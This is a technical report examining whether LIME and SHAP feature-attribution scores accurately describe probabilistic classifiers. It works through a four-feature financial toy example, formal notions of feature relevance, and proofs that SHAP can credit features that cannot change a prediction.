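# Whether LIME and SHAP scores accurately describe probabilistic classifiers

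## Probabilistic classifiers, LIME, SHAP and an example with four features

LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a numerical score for how much it counted towards or against the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Both methods became standard tools. The SHAP paper had more than 29,000 citations by October 2025, according to *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor thesis that supplies proofs the SHAP paper left out.

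Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation is a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count for flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge of flu and decide whether to believe the model. Lawmakers are also interested in such explanations. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) cite the European Union's data protection regulation and the notices that American credit law requires for adverse decisions.

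LIME and SHAP can both work by feeding a model inputs and recording its outputs, so people can apply them to almost any model, from a decision tree to a deep neural network. But because neither method needs to look inside the model, the scores could misrepresent what it does.

### Descriptive accuracy

The quality in doubt is descriptive accuracy, which *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines as the degree to which an explanation "objectively captures the relationships" that a model has learned. The paper distinguishes this from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model approximates the data. A failure of either can lead to errors when somebody uses a model to learn about the world. The two are independent, so a bad model can have an accurate explanation, which is what someone looking for the model's faults would want. The paper's third requirement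 is relevancy, which is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into its problem.

Murdoch and colleagues' definition is informal. It refers to a degree without fixing a scale, and nobody could use it to prove that a given method passes or fails. In *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023) set out to replace it with conditions precise enough to use in proofs. They start by comparing explanations to arguments. The prediction is like a claim, the features in the explanation are like the evidence for it, and a warrant must connect the two. On this view, an explanation is accurate if the warrant exists in the classifier's behaviour.

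Albini and colleagues arrive at three properties, which this report calls naive accuracy, structural accuracy and sign accuracy. Naive accuracy requires that changing any feature in the explanation alone can change the predicted probability at this input. Structural accuracy requires that every link between two variables in the explanation is a direct link in the classifier's structure. Sign accuracy requires that changing a positively scored feature always lowers the probability and changing a negatively scored one always raises it. They proved that neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees any of the three.

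### Probabilistic classifiers and the toy example

A probabilistic classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of feature values, and computes the probability $P(C=\omega \mid x)$ for every possible value $\omega$ of a class variable $C$. It predicts the most probable value. Albini and colleagues treat the discrete case, in which every variable has a finite set of possible values, with at least two features and possibly several class variables. LIME and SHAP explain the probability of the predicted value at a single input. A different input needs its own explanation, in which the same feature may well get a different score.

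The definition includes many kinds of classifier. Albini and colleagues' experiments use Bayesian network classifiers, which compute probabilities from a graph of dependencies between variables, and chains of classifiers, in which the output of one is an input to the next.

Their running example is an invented classifier for a financial setting. It has four features, each of which is either + or −:

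- *s*, the trend of the company's share price
- *d*, a devaluation of the currency
- *h*, a healthy housing market
- *n*, a cycle of negative breaking news

There are two class variables, also + or −. One is *c*, a drop in consumer confidence, and the other is *e*, a problematic external event. Albini and colleagues print the classifier as a table with a column for each of the 16 inputs, but the table is much simpler than it looks. The share price has no effect on *c*, and the other three features affect *e* only by way of *c*. So eight rows are enough:

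| *d* | *h* | *n* | P(*c*=+) | predicted *c* | P(*e*=+) if *s* is + | P(*e*=+) if *s* is − |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 0.60 | + | 0.60 | 1 |
| + | + | − | 0.35 | − | 0 | 0.35 |
| + | − | + | 1 | + | 0.60 | 1 |
| + | − | − | 0.60 | + | 0.60 | 1 |
| − | + | + | 0.60 | + | 0.60 | 1 |
| − | + | − | 0 | − | 0 | 0.35 |
| − | − | + | 1 | + | 0.60 | 1 |
| − | − | − | 0.35 | − | 0 | 0.35 |

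Two rules reproduce all of the predictions for *e*. First, *c* is + when *n* is +, or when *d* is + and *h* is −. Bad news is therefore enough to lower consumer confidence, and without bad news, confidence falls only if there is both a devaluation and an unhealthy housing market. Second, P(*e*=+) depends only on *s* and *c*. It is 0.60 when both are +, 0 when only *s* is +, 1 when only *c* is +, and 0.35 when both are −.

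Albini and colleagues also present the example as a chain of two classifiers. The first predicts *c* from *d*, *h* and *n*, and the second predicts *e* from *s* and *c*. They call the list of the chain's five direct links (*d*, *h* and *n* to *c*, then *s* and *c* to *e*) a structural description. The second classifier receives only the predicted value of *c*, so its prediction for *e* is the same whether *c* was predicted to be + with probability 0.60 or with certainty.

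The input to explain has all four features at +. For this input, *c* is + and P(*e*=+) is 0.60, so the predicted value of *e* is +. The average of P(*e*=+) over all 16 inputs is 0.566. (Five of the eight rows have *c* at +, which gives an average of 0.375 in the column where *s* is + and 0.756 in the other.) The prediction is therefore only about 0.034 above the average, and SHAP divides this difference among the four features.

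### SHAP

The rule for dividing it comes from the theory of cooperative games. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. Suppose someone knows the profit $v(S)$ for every possible group $S$ of employees, or coalition. How much of the total should each employee get? The Shapley value pays each one an average of what their arrival adds to the profit, taken over all the groups they could have joined. For a feature $i$ out of a full set $F$, the formula is

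$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added one at a time in random order. With four features, this fraction is 1/4 for the empty coalition, 1/4 for the coalition of all three other features, and 1/12 for each of the six coalitions in between.

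To apply this to a classifier, we have to define $v(S)$. Most classifiers cannot run with a feature missing, so a feature usually can't be absent the way an employee can. SHAP therefore keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values, fills in the others with substitute values, and averages the resulting predictions. The rule that assigns each coalition its number in this way is called the value function.

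The substitutes can be chosen in several ways. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a conditional average, in which the substitutes follow the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. Because this is hard to compute, they also allow an approximation that ignores the dependence between known and missing features. Chen and colleagues call this approximation marginal, and describe a third, uniform version that draws each missing feature evenly from its whole range. The choice can matter a good deal on real data. Marginal sampling breaks the dependencies between features, as *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) points out, and may produce rows that could never occur. Conditional sampling avoids this but takes more computation. In the toy example, if all 16 inputs are equally likely, the features are independent and the three versions agree.

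The table below helps work out the score of *s* by hand. For each coalition of the other features, it gives the average of P(*e*=+) without *s* and then with *s* held at +.

| Coalition held at + | Average without *s* | Average with *s* at + | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.566 | 0.375 | −0.191 | 1/4 |
| *d* | 0.644 | 0.450 | −0.194 | 1/12 |
| *h* | 0.488 | 0.300 | −0.188 | 1/12 |
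| *n* | 0.800 | 0.600 | −0.200 | 1/12 |
| *d*, *h* | 0.488 | 0.300 | −0.188 | 1/12 |
| *d*, *n* | 0.800 | 0.600 | −0.200 | 1/12 |
| *h*, *n* | 0.800 | 0.600 | −0.200 | 1/12 |
| *d*, *h*, *n* | 0.800 | 0.600 | −0.200 | 1/4 |

In the row for *n*, *n* is +, so *c* is certain to be +. P(*e*=+) is then either 0.60 or 1 depending on *s*, with an average of 0.80. It drops to 0.60 once *s* is known to be +. The weighted sum of the differences across the rows is −0.195, which rounds to the −0.20 that Albini and colleagues report for *s*. Their scores for the other features are 0.25 for *n*, 0.03 for *d* and −0.05 for *h*.

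Only the last row of the table describes the actual input. The other seven show what *s* adds when at least one other feature has a substitute value. This hardly matters for *s*, because the difference is close to −0.2 in every row.

The argument for dividing the credit this way is that it has properties that seem desirable. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations of the form $g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z'_i$, where each $z'_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. They state three requirements for these explanations.

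Local accuracy requires $\phi_0$, the average prediction, plus all the scores to equal the actual prediction. In the example, the four published scores add up to 0.03, which matches the difference of 0.034 between the actual and average predictions up to rounding. The paper gives P(*e*=+) at this input as 1 in one sentence and 0.60 in the table, and the scores fit only the table's value. Despite its name, local accuracy is not one of the descriptive accuracy properties. It constrains only the sum of the scores, so moving 0.05 from *n*'s score to *h*'s would not violate it.

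Missingness requires that a feature absent from the simplified input, such as a word that does not occur in the text the classifier is given, gets a score of zero. In a table of data where every feature has a value, no feature is absent, so the requirement does not apply. Missingness does not require a score of zero for a feature that is present but has no effect.

Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in model B as in model A, its score in B is at least as high as in A.

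Lundberg and Lee's theorem is that the Shapley formula gives the only explanation of this form with all three properties. The theorem is not quite right as stated, because it omits symmetry, a condition in the game-theoretic theorem it is based on. Symmetry requires two features that contribute equally to every coalition to get equal scores. Lundberg and Lee considered it redundant because they thought consistency implied it. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample and shows that uniqueness holds once symmetry is restored. This correction does not change any SHAP score. Albini and colleagues remark that none of Lundberg and Lee's three properties concerns the internal working of the model. This matters more for descriptive accuracy, because it means the theorem does not establish whether the scores describe the model accurately.

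The formula also requires much more computation as features are added, because the number of coalitions doubles with each one, from 16 for four features to more than a million for twenty. Software therefore usually estimates the scores or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### LIME

LIME computes its scores by fitting a simple model to the complicated one near the input. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes in detail how the public software does this for tabular data, and the settings below are the defaults described there.

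LIME first generates 5,000 neighbours of the input. It draws each feature separately, ignoring correlations between features. For a numerical feature, it divides the range into four bins with equal shares of the data, picks a bin at random and draws a value from it. For a categorical feature, it draws a value according to how often each one occurs in the training data. For each neighbour, it also records a 1 for every feature whose bin or value matches the original input and a 0 otherwise. In the toy example, a neighbour might have *s* and *h* at + and *d* and *n* at −, and its record would be (1, 0, 1, 0) in the order *s*, *d*, *h*, *n*.

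The second step is to run the classifier on every neighbour. For the neighbour just described, *c* is − and *s* is +, so P(*e*=+) is 0.

LIME then weights each neighbour by its closeness to the input, which makes the method "local". A neighbour that differs from the input in $k$ features gets the weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where the default width is $\nu=\sqrt{0.75m}$ for $m$ features. With four features, the weights are 1, 0.85, 0.72, 0.61 and 0.51 as $k$ goes from 0 to 4. A neighbour that differs in every feature has a weight of about 0.51 at the default width, however many features there are. A picture in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper shows distant samples shrinking to almost nothing, but the default for tables gives even the most distant samples about half the maximum weight.

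Finally the software fits a linear model to the records. It looks for the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{k}\pi_k\Bigl(f(x_k)-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j z_{kj}\Bigr)^2,$$

where $f(x_k)$ is the classifier's probability for neighbour $k$, $\pi_k$ its weight and $z_{kj}$ its record for feature $j$. There is also a small penalty on large coefficients, but with 5,000 samples Garreau and von Luxburg find that it makes practically no difference at ordinary widths. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of feature $j$. Because the neighbours are random, a second run gives slightly different scores. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the scores settle around fixed values as the number of neighbours grows.

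Ribeiro and colleagues write that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled neighbours and reporting it to the user. The toy classifier has this problem on a small scale, because the effect of *d* depends on the values of *h* and *n*, and a sum with one coefficient per feature cannot represent that dependence.

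LIME and SHAP are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. LIME's linear model has the same form as Lundberg and Lee's $g$, and they proved that the same kind of regression returns the Shapley values if one drops the penalty and changes the weights. With four features, the required weights are 1/4 for coalitions of one or three features and 1/8 for coalitions of two. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the fit to pass exactly through the average prediction and the actual prediction. LIME's weights don't force the fit through these two values, so its scores need not add up to the difference between them.

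### From scores to named features

Naive and sign accuracy apply to sets of features, but LIME and SHAP give each feature a numerical score, so Albini and colleagues convert the scores into sets by sign. Features with scores above zero form the positive set, features with scores below zero form the negative set, and features with scores of exactly zero are left out of the explanation. For the toy input, SHAP's positive set is {*n*, *d*} and its negative set is {*s*, *h*}, so the explanation includes all four features.

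This ignores the size of the scores. It includes *d*, with a score of 0.03, alongside *n*, with 0.25, which may seem unfair to SHAP to someone who thinks of small scores as noise. Albini and colleagues allow for a shorter explanation that keeps only the features with the largest scores. But their objection to a wrongly named feature depends little on the size of its score, because any positive score suggests to the user that the feature's current value played some part in the outcome.

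Developers and users both act on such suggestions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a data set in which the patient's identification number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. They argue that explanations would expose a model that relied on this number, because it would appear in the list of features. But if features can appear in the list without affecting the prediction, a developer may try to fix a fault that the model does not have.

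Albini and colleagues give the example of a medical system that predicts a patient has a high risk of some disease and explains the prediction partly by a high value in the patient's blood test. The patient trusts the system and changes their lifestyle to lower the value, but the system would have made the same prediction if the value had been low. (An explanation of the model doesn't establish whether the blood value is related to the disease itself.) If the patient finds out, they will trust the system less, even if the diagnosis was correct. If they never find out, they will keep trusting it, and a possibly misleading system will stay in use. Albini and colleagues count this as a form of unfairness that differs from bias against a particular group, because a method that produces such explanations can mislead any of its users.

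## What it means for a feature to be irrelevant to one prediction

The patient in the medical example changed their lifestyle for nothing, because the system would have made the same prediction with a low blood value. Naive accuracy turns that complaint into a test. Suppose a classifier predicts the class value $\omega$ for an input $x$, and an explanation names some of the features. Albini and colleagues count the explanation as accurate in this sense if, for every feature it names, there is an input $x'$ that differs from $x$ in that feature alone and has

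$$P(C=\omega\mid x')\neq P(C=\omega\mid x).$$

In the toy classifier each feature has only one other value, so the test takes four more predictions. These are the results when the starting point is the input with all four features at +:

| Feature changed to − | P(*e*=+) | P(*c*=+) | Predicted *c* and *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.60 | both + |
| *s* | 1 | 0.60 | both + |
| *d* | 0.60 | 0.60 | both + |
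| *h* | 0.60 | 1 | both + |
| *n* | 0 | 0.35 | both − |

An explanation of *e* may therefore name *s* and *n* but not *d* or *h*. An explanation of *c* may name only *h* and *n*. The feature *h* is relevant to *c* but not to *e* because *e* depends on *c* only through *c*'s predicted value, which stays at +.

Albini and colleagues describe naive accuracy as a "very weak pre-requisite", and it is weak in several respects. A named feature needs only one alternative value that changes the probability, even if eight others don't. A change from 0.600 to 0.601 would count. The predicted class doesn't have to change, which is why they consider the property too weak to define a counterfactual explanation (a description of a change that would have produced a different decision). An explanation that names no features also passes, because the condition applies only to named features.

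### Three kinds of irrelevance

"Irrelevant" can mean at least three things here. A feature is unused if changing it makes no difference to the output at any input. It is individually irrelevant if changing it alone makes no difference at the input being explained, and naive accuracy excludes such features. Logical irrelevance is stricter than individual irrelevance but less strict than being unused.

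For a given input, changing certain sets of features can change the classifier's output. Researchers who study explanations with formal logic call such a set a contrastive explanation if it is minimal, meaning that changing only some of its features cannot change the output. A feature is logically irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no contrastive explanation.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three binary features. The output equals the second feature when the first is 1, and the third feature when the first is 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and changing either the first or the second feature alone makes it 1. These are the only minimal sets of changes that alter the output. Neither includes the third feature, so that feature is logically irrelevant to this prediction, although the classifier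 uses it at other inputs.

At (1, 1, 1), however, the output is 1, and changing the third feature alone does not affect it because the switch points to the second. Changing the switch alone has no effect either, because the third feature is also 1. Changing both makes the output 0, so the third feature is individually irrelevant at this input but logically relevant.

The three kinds of irrelevance can be ordered from strongest to weakest, provided they all concern the same output. An unused feature is always logically irrelevant, because any set of changes that alters the output would still alter it without the change to that feature, so no minimal set includes it. A logically irrelevant feature is always individually irrelevant, because a feature that alters the output on its own is a minimal set of one. The switch example shows that the converse of each claim is false.

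### Sufficient sets

Logical relevance can also be defined by starting from the features that stay fixed. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. A minimal sufficient set is called an abductive explanation. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

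Sufficient sets and contrastive explanations always identify the same features as relevant. A sufficient set must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, since otherwise changing the features in that explanation could still alter the output. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that meet this condition. For the switch at (1, 1, 1), the minimal sets of changes are {second} and {first, third}, so the minimal sufficient sets are {first, second} and {second, third}. All three features appear in both lists.

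In the toy example, fixing *s* and *n* at + is sufficient for the probability of 0.60, because *n* at + keeps *c* at + whatever *d* and *h* are. Every sufficient set must contain both *s* and *n*, because the probability could become 1 if *s* changed or 0 if *n* changed. So {*s*, *n*} is the only minimal sufficient set, which makes *d* and *h* logically irrelevant as well as individually irrelevant. The classifier still uses *d* and *h* for other inputs. When *n* is − and *s* is +, a devaluation in an unhealthy housing market gives a probability of 0.60, and changing either *d* or *h* lowers it to 0.

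A proof by Huang and colleagues connects this vocabulary with naive accuracy. They show that some minimal sufficient set omits a given feature exactly when all the other features together are sufficient without it. But if the others are sufficient, changing that feature alone cannot alter the output. A necessary feature is thus the same thing as an individually relevant one, and naive accuracy permits an explanation to name only necessary features, with the probability as the output. Put like that, it sounds a good deal less weak. (*ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explaining classifiers, defines a necessary feature in the same way, as one that every sufficient set contains.)

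Because necessity is so strict, it is easy to check. For a feature with a handful of values, the check takes one prediction per alternative value. Checking relevance can require a search through many sets of features. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. Necessity can be decided in polynomial time for the same classifiers, and both questions are tractable for decision trees.

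All of these definitions range over every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, note that the usual definition of an abductive explanation suits independent features, and that ignoring constraints between features can produce a great many redundant explanations. Constraints can also change which features are relevant. Suppose a devaluation always brings bad news, so *n* is never − when *d* is +. Changing *n* alone in the toy input then produces an impossible case, and naive accuracy permits an explanation to name *n* only because of that case. Among possible inputs, fixing *s* and *d* guarantees 0.60 just as fixing *s* and *n* does, so *d* is no longer logically irrelevant. Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by their coverage, the set of inputs each one explains. On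 that measure {*s*, *d*} is the poorer explanation, since it covers only two of the four inputs that {*s*, *n*} covers.

### Probability or predicted label

Huang and colleagues define relevance for the predicted class, or label, whereas naive accuracy concerns the probability of that class. The order of the three kinds no longer holds if someone switches between the label and its probability halfway through.

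In the toy example, *e* and *c* have the same predicted value at all 16 inputs, and the share price *s* has no effect on *c*. So *s* is unused in predicting the label of *e*, which is the strongest kind of irrelevance. Yet changing *s* moves P(*e*=+) from 0.60 to 1, so naive accuracy permits an explanation to name *s*. Someone would call this a mistake if they judged explanations by the label, but not if they judged them by the probability.

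With three or more classes, changing a feature can also change the predicted class without changing the probability of the original one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and changing one feature makes them 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The predicted class changes from the first to the second, but the probability of the first is still 0.4. Naive accuracy uses only the probability of the originally predicted class, so it would exclude a feature that can change the decision. This seems to be an unintended gap in the definition. It cannot arise with two classes (ties aside), because the label then changes only if both probabilities do.

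In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) make the choice of output explicit by defining sufficient sets and sets of changes in terms of when two outputs count as similar. Outputs are similar for a classifier if the class is the same, and for a model that returns a number if they differ by no more than a threshold $\delta$, which can be zero. Treating the probability as a number and setting $\delta$ to zero gives the standard that naive accuracy uses. Setting $\delta$ to 0.5 instead removes *s* from the toy explanation and leaves only *n*, the same result as for the label.

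Whether to explain the predicted class or the probability depends on how the prediction is used. A feature that moves an approval probability from 0.97 to 0.98 matters little to an applicant who only gets a yes or a no. If an insurer sets a premium from the probability, a change of that size changes the premium.

### Fidelity and Sensitivity

Naive accuracy resembles an older requirement, fidelity, which measures how closely a simple stand-in model reproduces the original model's predictions. Albini and colleagues distinguish fidelity from descriptive accuracy by saying that fidelity concerns a model's input-output behaviour and descriptive accuracy concerns its inner workings. That account of descriptive accuracy fits structural accuracy but not naive accuracy, which anyone can check by giving the classifier inputs and recording its probabilities. If two classifiers return the same probabilities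 at every input, naive accuracy permits the same features for both, even if their inner workings differ.

Fidelity compares two sets of predictions, while naive accuracy compares a list of named features with the effects of changing them. An exact copy of the toy classifier has perfect fidelity, but someone who explained the all-plus prediction by listing the four features the copy uses would violate naive accuracy twice. An explanation that names only *n* satisfies naive accuracy but doesn't help reproduce any of the probabilities.

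The other requirement is the Sensitivity axiom that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed for methods that score the inputs of a neural network relative to a baseline, a neutral reference input such as a black image. It has two parts, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as separate axioms:

- **Sensitivity(a):** if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a score other than zero.
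- **Sensitivity(b):** if the function does not depend on a feature at all, that feature must get a score of zero.

Albini and colleagues see a similarity but call the perspective slightly different. They want the model to justify a feature's presence in the explanation, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues want certain features to be present. This contrast holds for part (a). Part (b) does exclude features, but only unused ones. The toy classifier has none, so part (b) does not rule out crediting *d* and *h*.

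The two requirements are compatible. Whenever part (a) requires a score for a feature, the baseline differs from the input in that feature alone and has a different prediction, so naive accuracy allows the explanation to name the feature. Naive accuracy also implies part (b), since an unused feature is individually irrelevant at every input. But it has no equivalent of part (a), so an explanation can leave out the feature that mattered most and still satisfy it. Part (a) offers little protection against this either. If the baseline for the toy input has all four features at −, it differs from the input in four features, so part (a) does not apply.

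### The either-or classifier

Apart from the three-class gap, naive accuracy has given sensible results so far, but it has problems when a prediction has more than one adequate reason. One example is a classifier with two binary features that returns a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is 1, and 0.1 otherwise.

| Input | Probability | Individually relevant | Logically relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
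| (0, 0) | 0.1 | both | both |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | first | first |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | second | second |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | neither | both |

At (1, 1), changing either feature alone leaves the probability at 0.9. Under naive accuracy, an explanation therefore cannot name either feature, so only the empty explanation passes. Under the logical standard, both features are relevant, because fixing either one is enough to guarantee that probability, and the only minimal set of changes that alters it contains both.

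Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a guarantor or own a house. If an applicant has only a guarantor, an explanation that lists the necessary features will include the guarantor. If the applicant also owns a house, neither feature is necessary, so the explanation will be empty. More elaborate classifiers have the same problem. Huang and colleagues describe one that predicts 1 when at least two of three features are 1. When all three are 1, any two are sufficient and none is necessary.

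Designers of scoring methods for neural networks call this situation saturation, and several treat a method's failure to credit the features involved as a fault. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. At (1, 1), setting either input to 0 doesn't change the output. They conclude that methods that perturb one input at a time can underestimate the importance of such features, and their method, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a reference state partly to avoid this. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) includes a test with two image patches, either of which is enough for the exact prediction, where the desired result is for a method to credit both.

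A method that credits both patches is not necessarily accurate, however. In the same experiments, Guided Backpropagation credited both patches but also credited a patch with no influence on the output. A requirement that excludes irrelevant features is still useful, even to someone who thinks that naive accuracy excludes too many features.

How to divide credit between features that work together is also partly a matter of taste. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with both at 0 in the baseline. At the input (1, 3), their method gives all the credit to the smaller number, while a Shapley method splits it equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues fault one of their own scoring rules for giving the smaller number all the credit in the same function, because this can hide the relevance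 of the other.

At (1, 1), naive accuracy also conflicts directly with local accuracy, SHAP's rule that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If the four inputs are equally likely, the average prediction is 0.7, so the scores must add up to 0.2 (SHAP gives each feature 0.1). At least one score must therefore be nonzero, but naive accuracy requires both to be zero. No scoring method can satisfy both requirements on this classifier, so any method whose scores add up in this way must sometimes violate naive accuracy.

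It is hard to call this a defect in the requirement for a user who acts on one feature at a time. If the applicant with a guarantor and a house is told that the guarantor counted, and goes to some trouble to keep the guarantor, the effort makes no difference to the outcome. The applicant is then in much the same position as the patient with the blood test.

An auditor, by contrast, needs the logical standard. One reason Huang and colleagues give for studying relevance is the need to know whether a sensitive feature can occur in some explanation. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who lives in a certain district or holds a certain nationality. If both apply to an applicant, naive accuracy would keep nationality out of the explanation, even though nationality alone is enough for the model to refuse.

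Albini and colleagues mention a dual requirement, that the features an explanation omits should be irrelevant, and defer it to future work. They reason that an included feature must be relevant, whereas an omitted one may just be less important. This is a reasonable defence of short explanations, but it doesn't settle the either-or case, where the property forces the omission. The property is rather strict about which features an explanation must exclude, though it never requires one to be included.

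A milder rule would exclude only logically irrelevant features. It would allow an explanation to name both features at (1, 1), but applying it would require a harder computation for many classifiers. So it is debatable whether a method makes an error when it names a feature that is individually irrelevant but logically relevant. The toy classifier is a counterexample under either rule, because SHAP gives *d* a score of 0.03 even though *s* and *n* guarantee the probability of 0.60 whether or not there is a devaluation.

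## Why exact SHAP scores credit features that cannot change the prediction

The toy classifier has only 16 inputs, so we can compute its SHAP scores exactly, and the score for *d* is not a sampling error. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the scores for *e* are −0.195 for *s*, 0.026 for *d*, −0.051 for *h* and 0.255 for *n*. Before rounding, they add up to 0.034, as local accuracy requires.

This table shows where the score of *d* comes from. For each coalition of the other features, it gives the average of P(*e*=+) without *d* and then with *d* held at +.

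| Coalition held at + | Average without *d* | Average with *d* at + | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.566 | 0.644 | 0.078 | 1/4 |
| *s* | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.075 | 1/12 |
| *h* | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0 | 1/12 |
| *n* | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 1/12 |
| *s*, *h* | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 1/12 |
| *s*, *n* | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 1/12 |
| *h*, *n* | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 1/12 |
| *s*, *h*, *n* | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 1/4 |

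*d* makes a difference in only two rows, where *n* and *h* are both missing. The weighted sum is 0.078/4 + 0.075/12, or 0.026. A devaluation affects the prediction only when there is no bad news and the housing market is unhealthy. The actual input meets neither condition, so SHAP reaches that combination only by substituting values for both features. In the last row, where the other three features keep their actual values, *d* adds nothing.

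Changing the housing market feature, *h*, alone also leaves P(*e*=+) at 0.60, but its score is about twice the size of *d*'s. It contributes in the four rows where *n* is missing, because a healthy housing market can prevent a drop in confidence only when there is no bad news. Albini and colleagues point out the violation for *d*. Since *h* is a second violation, only two of the four features in the SHAP explanation can change the probability.

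Albini and colleagues use the example to prove that SHAP does not guarantee naive accuracy. One counterexample is enough, since a guarantee would have to hold for every classifier and every input. The example also rules out a guarantee of sign accuracy, because changing *d* neither raises nor lowers the probability.

SHAP credits a feature that cannot change the prediction even when the first classifier is taken on its own. Albini and colleagues report SHAP scores for *c* of 0.04 for *d*, −0.19 for *h* and 0.18 for *n*, yet changing *d* leaves P(*c*=+) at exactly 0.60. The problem therefore does not depend on the chain, where small changes in P(*c*=+) are lost because the second classifier receives only the predicted value of *c*.

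### Effects at other inputs

The general reason is that SHAP averages a feature's effect over many inputs, while naive accuracy concerns its effect at one. The Shapley formula can be rearranged to show this. Let $z$ be a list of values for every feature except $i$. Let $\Delta_i(z)$ be the prediction with $i$ at its actual value, minus the average prediction over all the values of $i$, with the other features at $z$ in both cases. If SHAP draws the missing features evenly and independently, the score is

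$$\phi_i=\sum_z \omega(z)\,\Delta_i(z),$$

where the weights $\omega(z)$ are all positive and add up to 1. The weight of $z$ depends on how often SHAP arrives at those values when it fills in missing features.

If $i$ is individually irrelevant at the input, $\Delta_i$ is zero when the other features have their actual values, because every value of $i$ gives the same prediction there. The other terms in the SHAP score can be nonzero, so the feature gets a score of zero only if it has no effect elsewhere or its effects elsewhere cancel.

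The score for *d* comes entirely from two terms, both with *h* and *n* at −. When *s* is +, the effect is 0.30 and the weight is 0.052. When *s* is −, the effect is 0.325 and the weight is 0.031. The products add up to 0.026. Neither combination of values occurs in the input that SHAP is supposed to explain.

When each of $m$ features has two values, the share of the weight that falls on the actual values is $(2-2^{1-m})/m$. This is about 47% for the four features of the toy classifier and 10% for twenty features. So when a model has many features, most of a score can come from combinations of values that don't describe the case at hand.

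The score also depends on how common those combinations are. Suppose bad news is present 90% of the time instead of half the time, and the other features are as before. The score of *d* then falls to about 0.005, a fifth of its previous value, although neither the classifier nor the prediction has changed. It stays above zero as long as SHAP sometimes substitutes a period without bad news.

The logical explanations described earlier, based on sufficient sets, also take account of the classifier's behaviour at every input, as Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) note in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, so looking at other inputs is not a fault in itself. Sufficiency requires the same output however the other features are filled in, whereas SHAP takes the average output.

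Huang and Marques-Silva show how this can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. Once a coalition is sufficient, its average already equals the prediction, so adding another feature can't change it. A feature's entire score must therefore come from insufficient coalitions. Adding a logically irrelevant feature never makes one of these sufficient, but it can still change the average. In the toy example, adding *d* leaves the empty coalition and {*s*} insufficient, and *d*'s score comes from these two rows.

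### When local accuracy rules out naive accuracy

The either-or classifier has already shown that local accuracy can make naive accuracy impossible, because two individually irrelevant features had to share a difference of 0.2. The same conflict arises for any classifier $f$ and any input $x$ at which

1. no feature, changed alone, changes the prediction $f(x)$, and
2. $f(x)$ differs from the average prediction $\phi_0$.

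The first condition means that naive accuracy requires every score to be zero. Local accuracy requires the scores to add up to $f(x)-\phi_0$, which is not zero by the second condition, so no set of scores can satisfy both requirements.

These are also the only cases in which the two requirements conflict. If some feature can change the prediction on its own, we could give it the entire difference and the other features zero. If the prediction equals the average, scores of zero for every feature satisfy both.

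The conflict remains when inputs are not equally likely. In the either-or classifier, the average prediction is below 0.9 whenever (0, 0) has nonzero probability. The conflict also occurs in larger classifiers, such as one that outputs the majority value of nine binary features. At 260 of the 512 inputs, at least six features agree, so changing any one feature cannot change the output. Because the average prediction is 0.5, every method with local accuracy must still give a nonzero score to at least one feature at each of these inputs.

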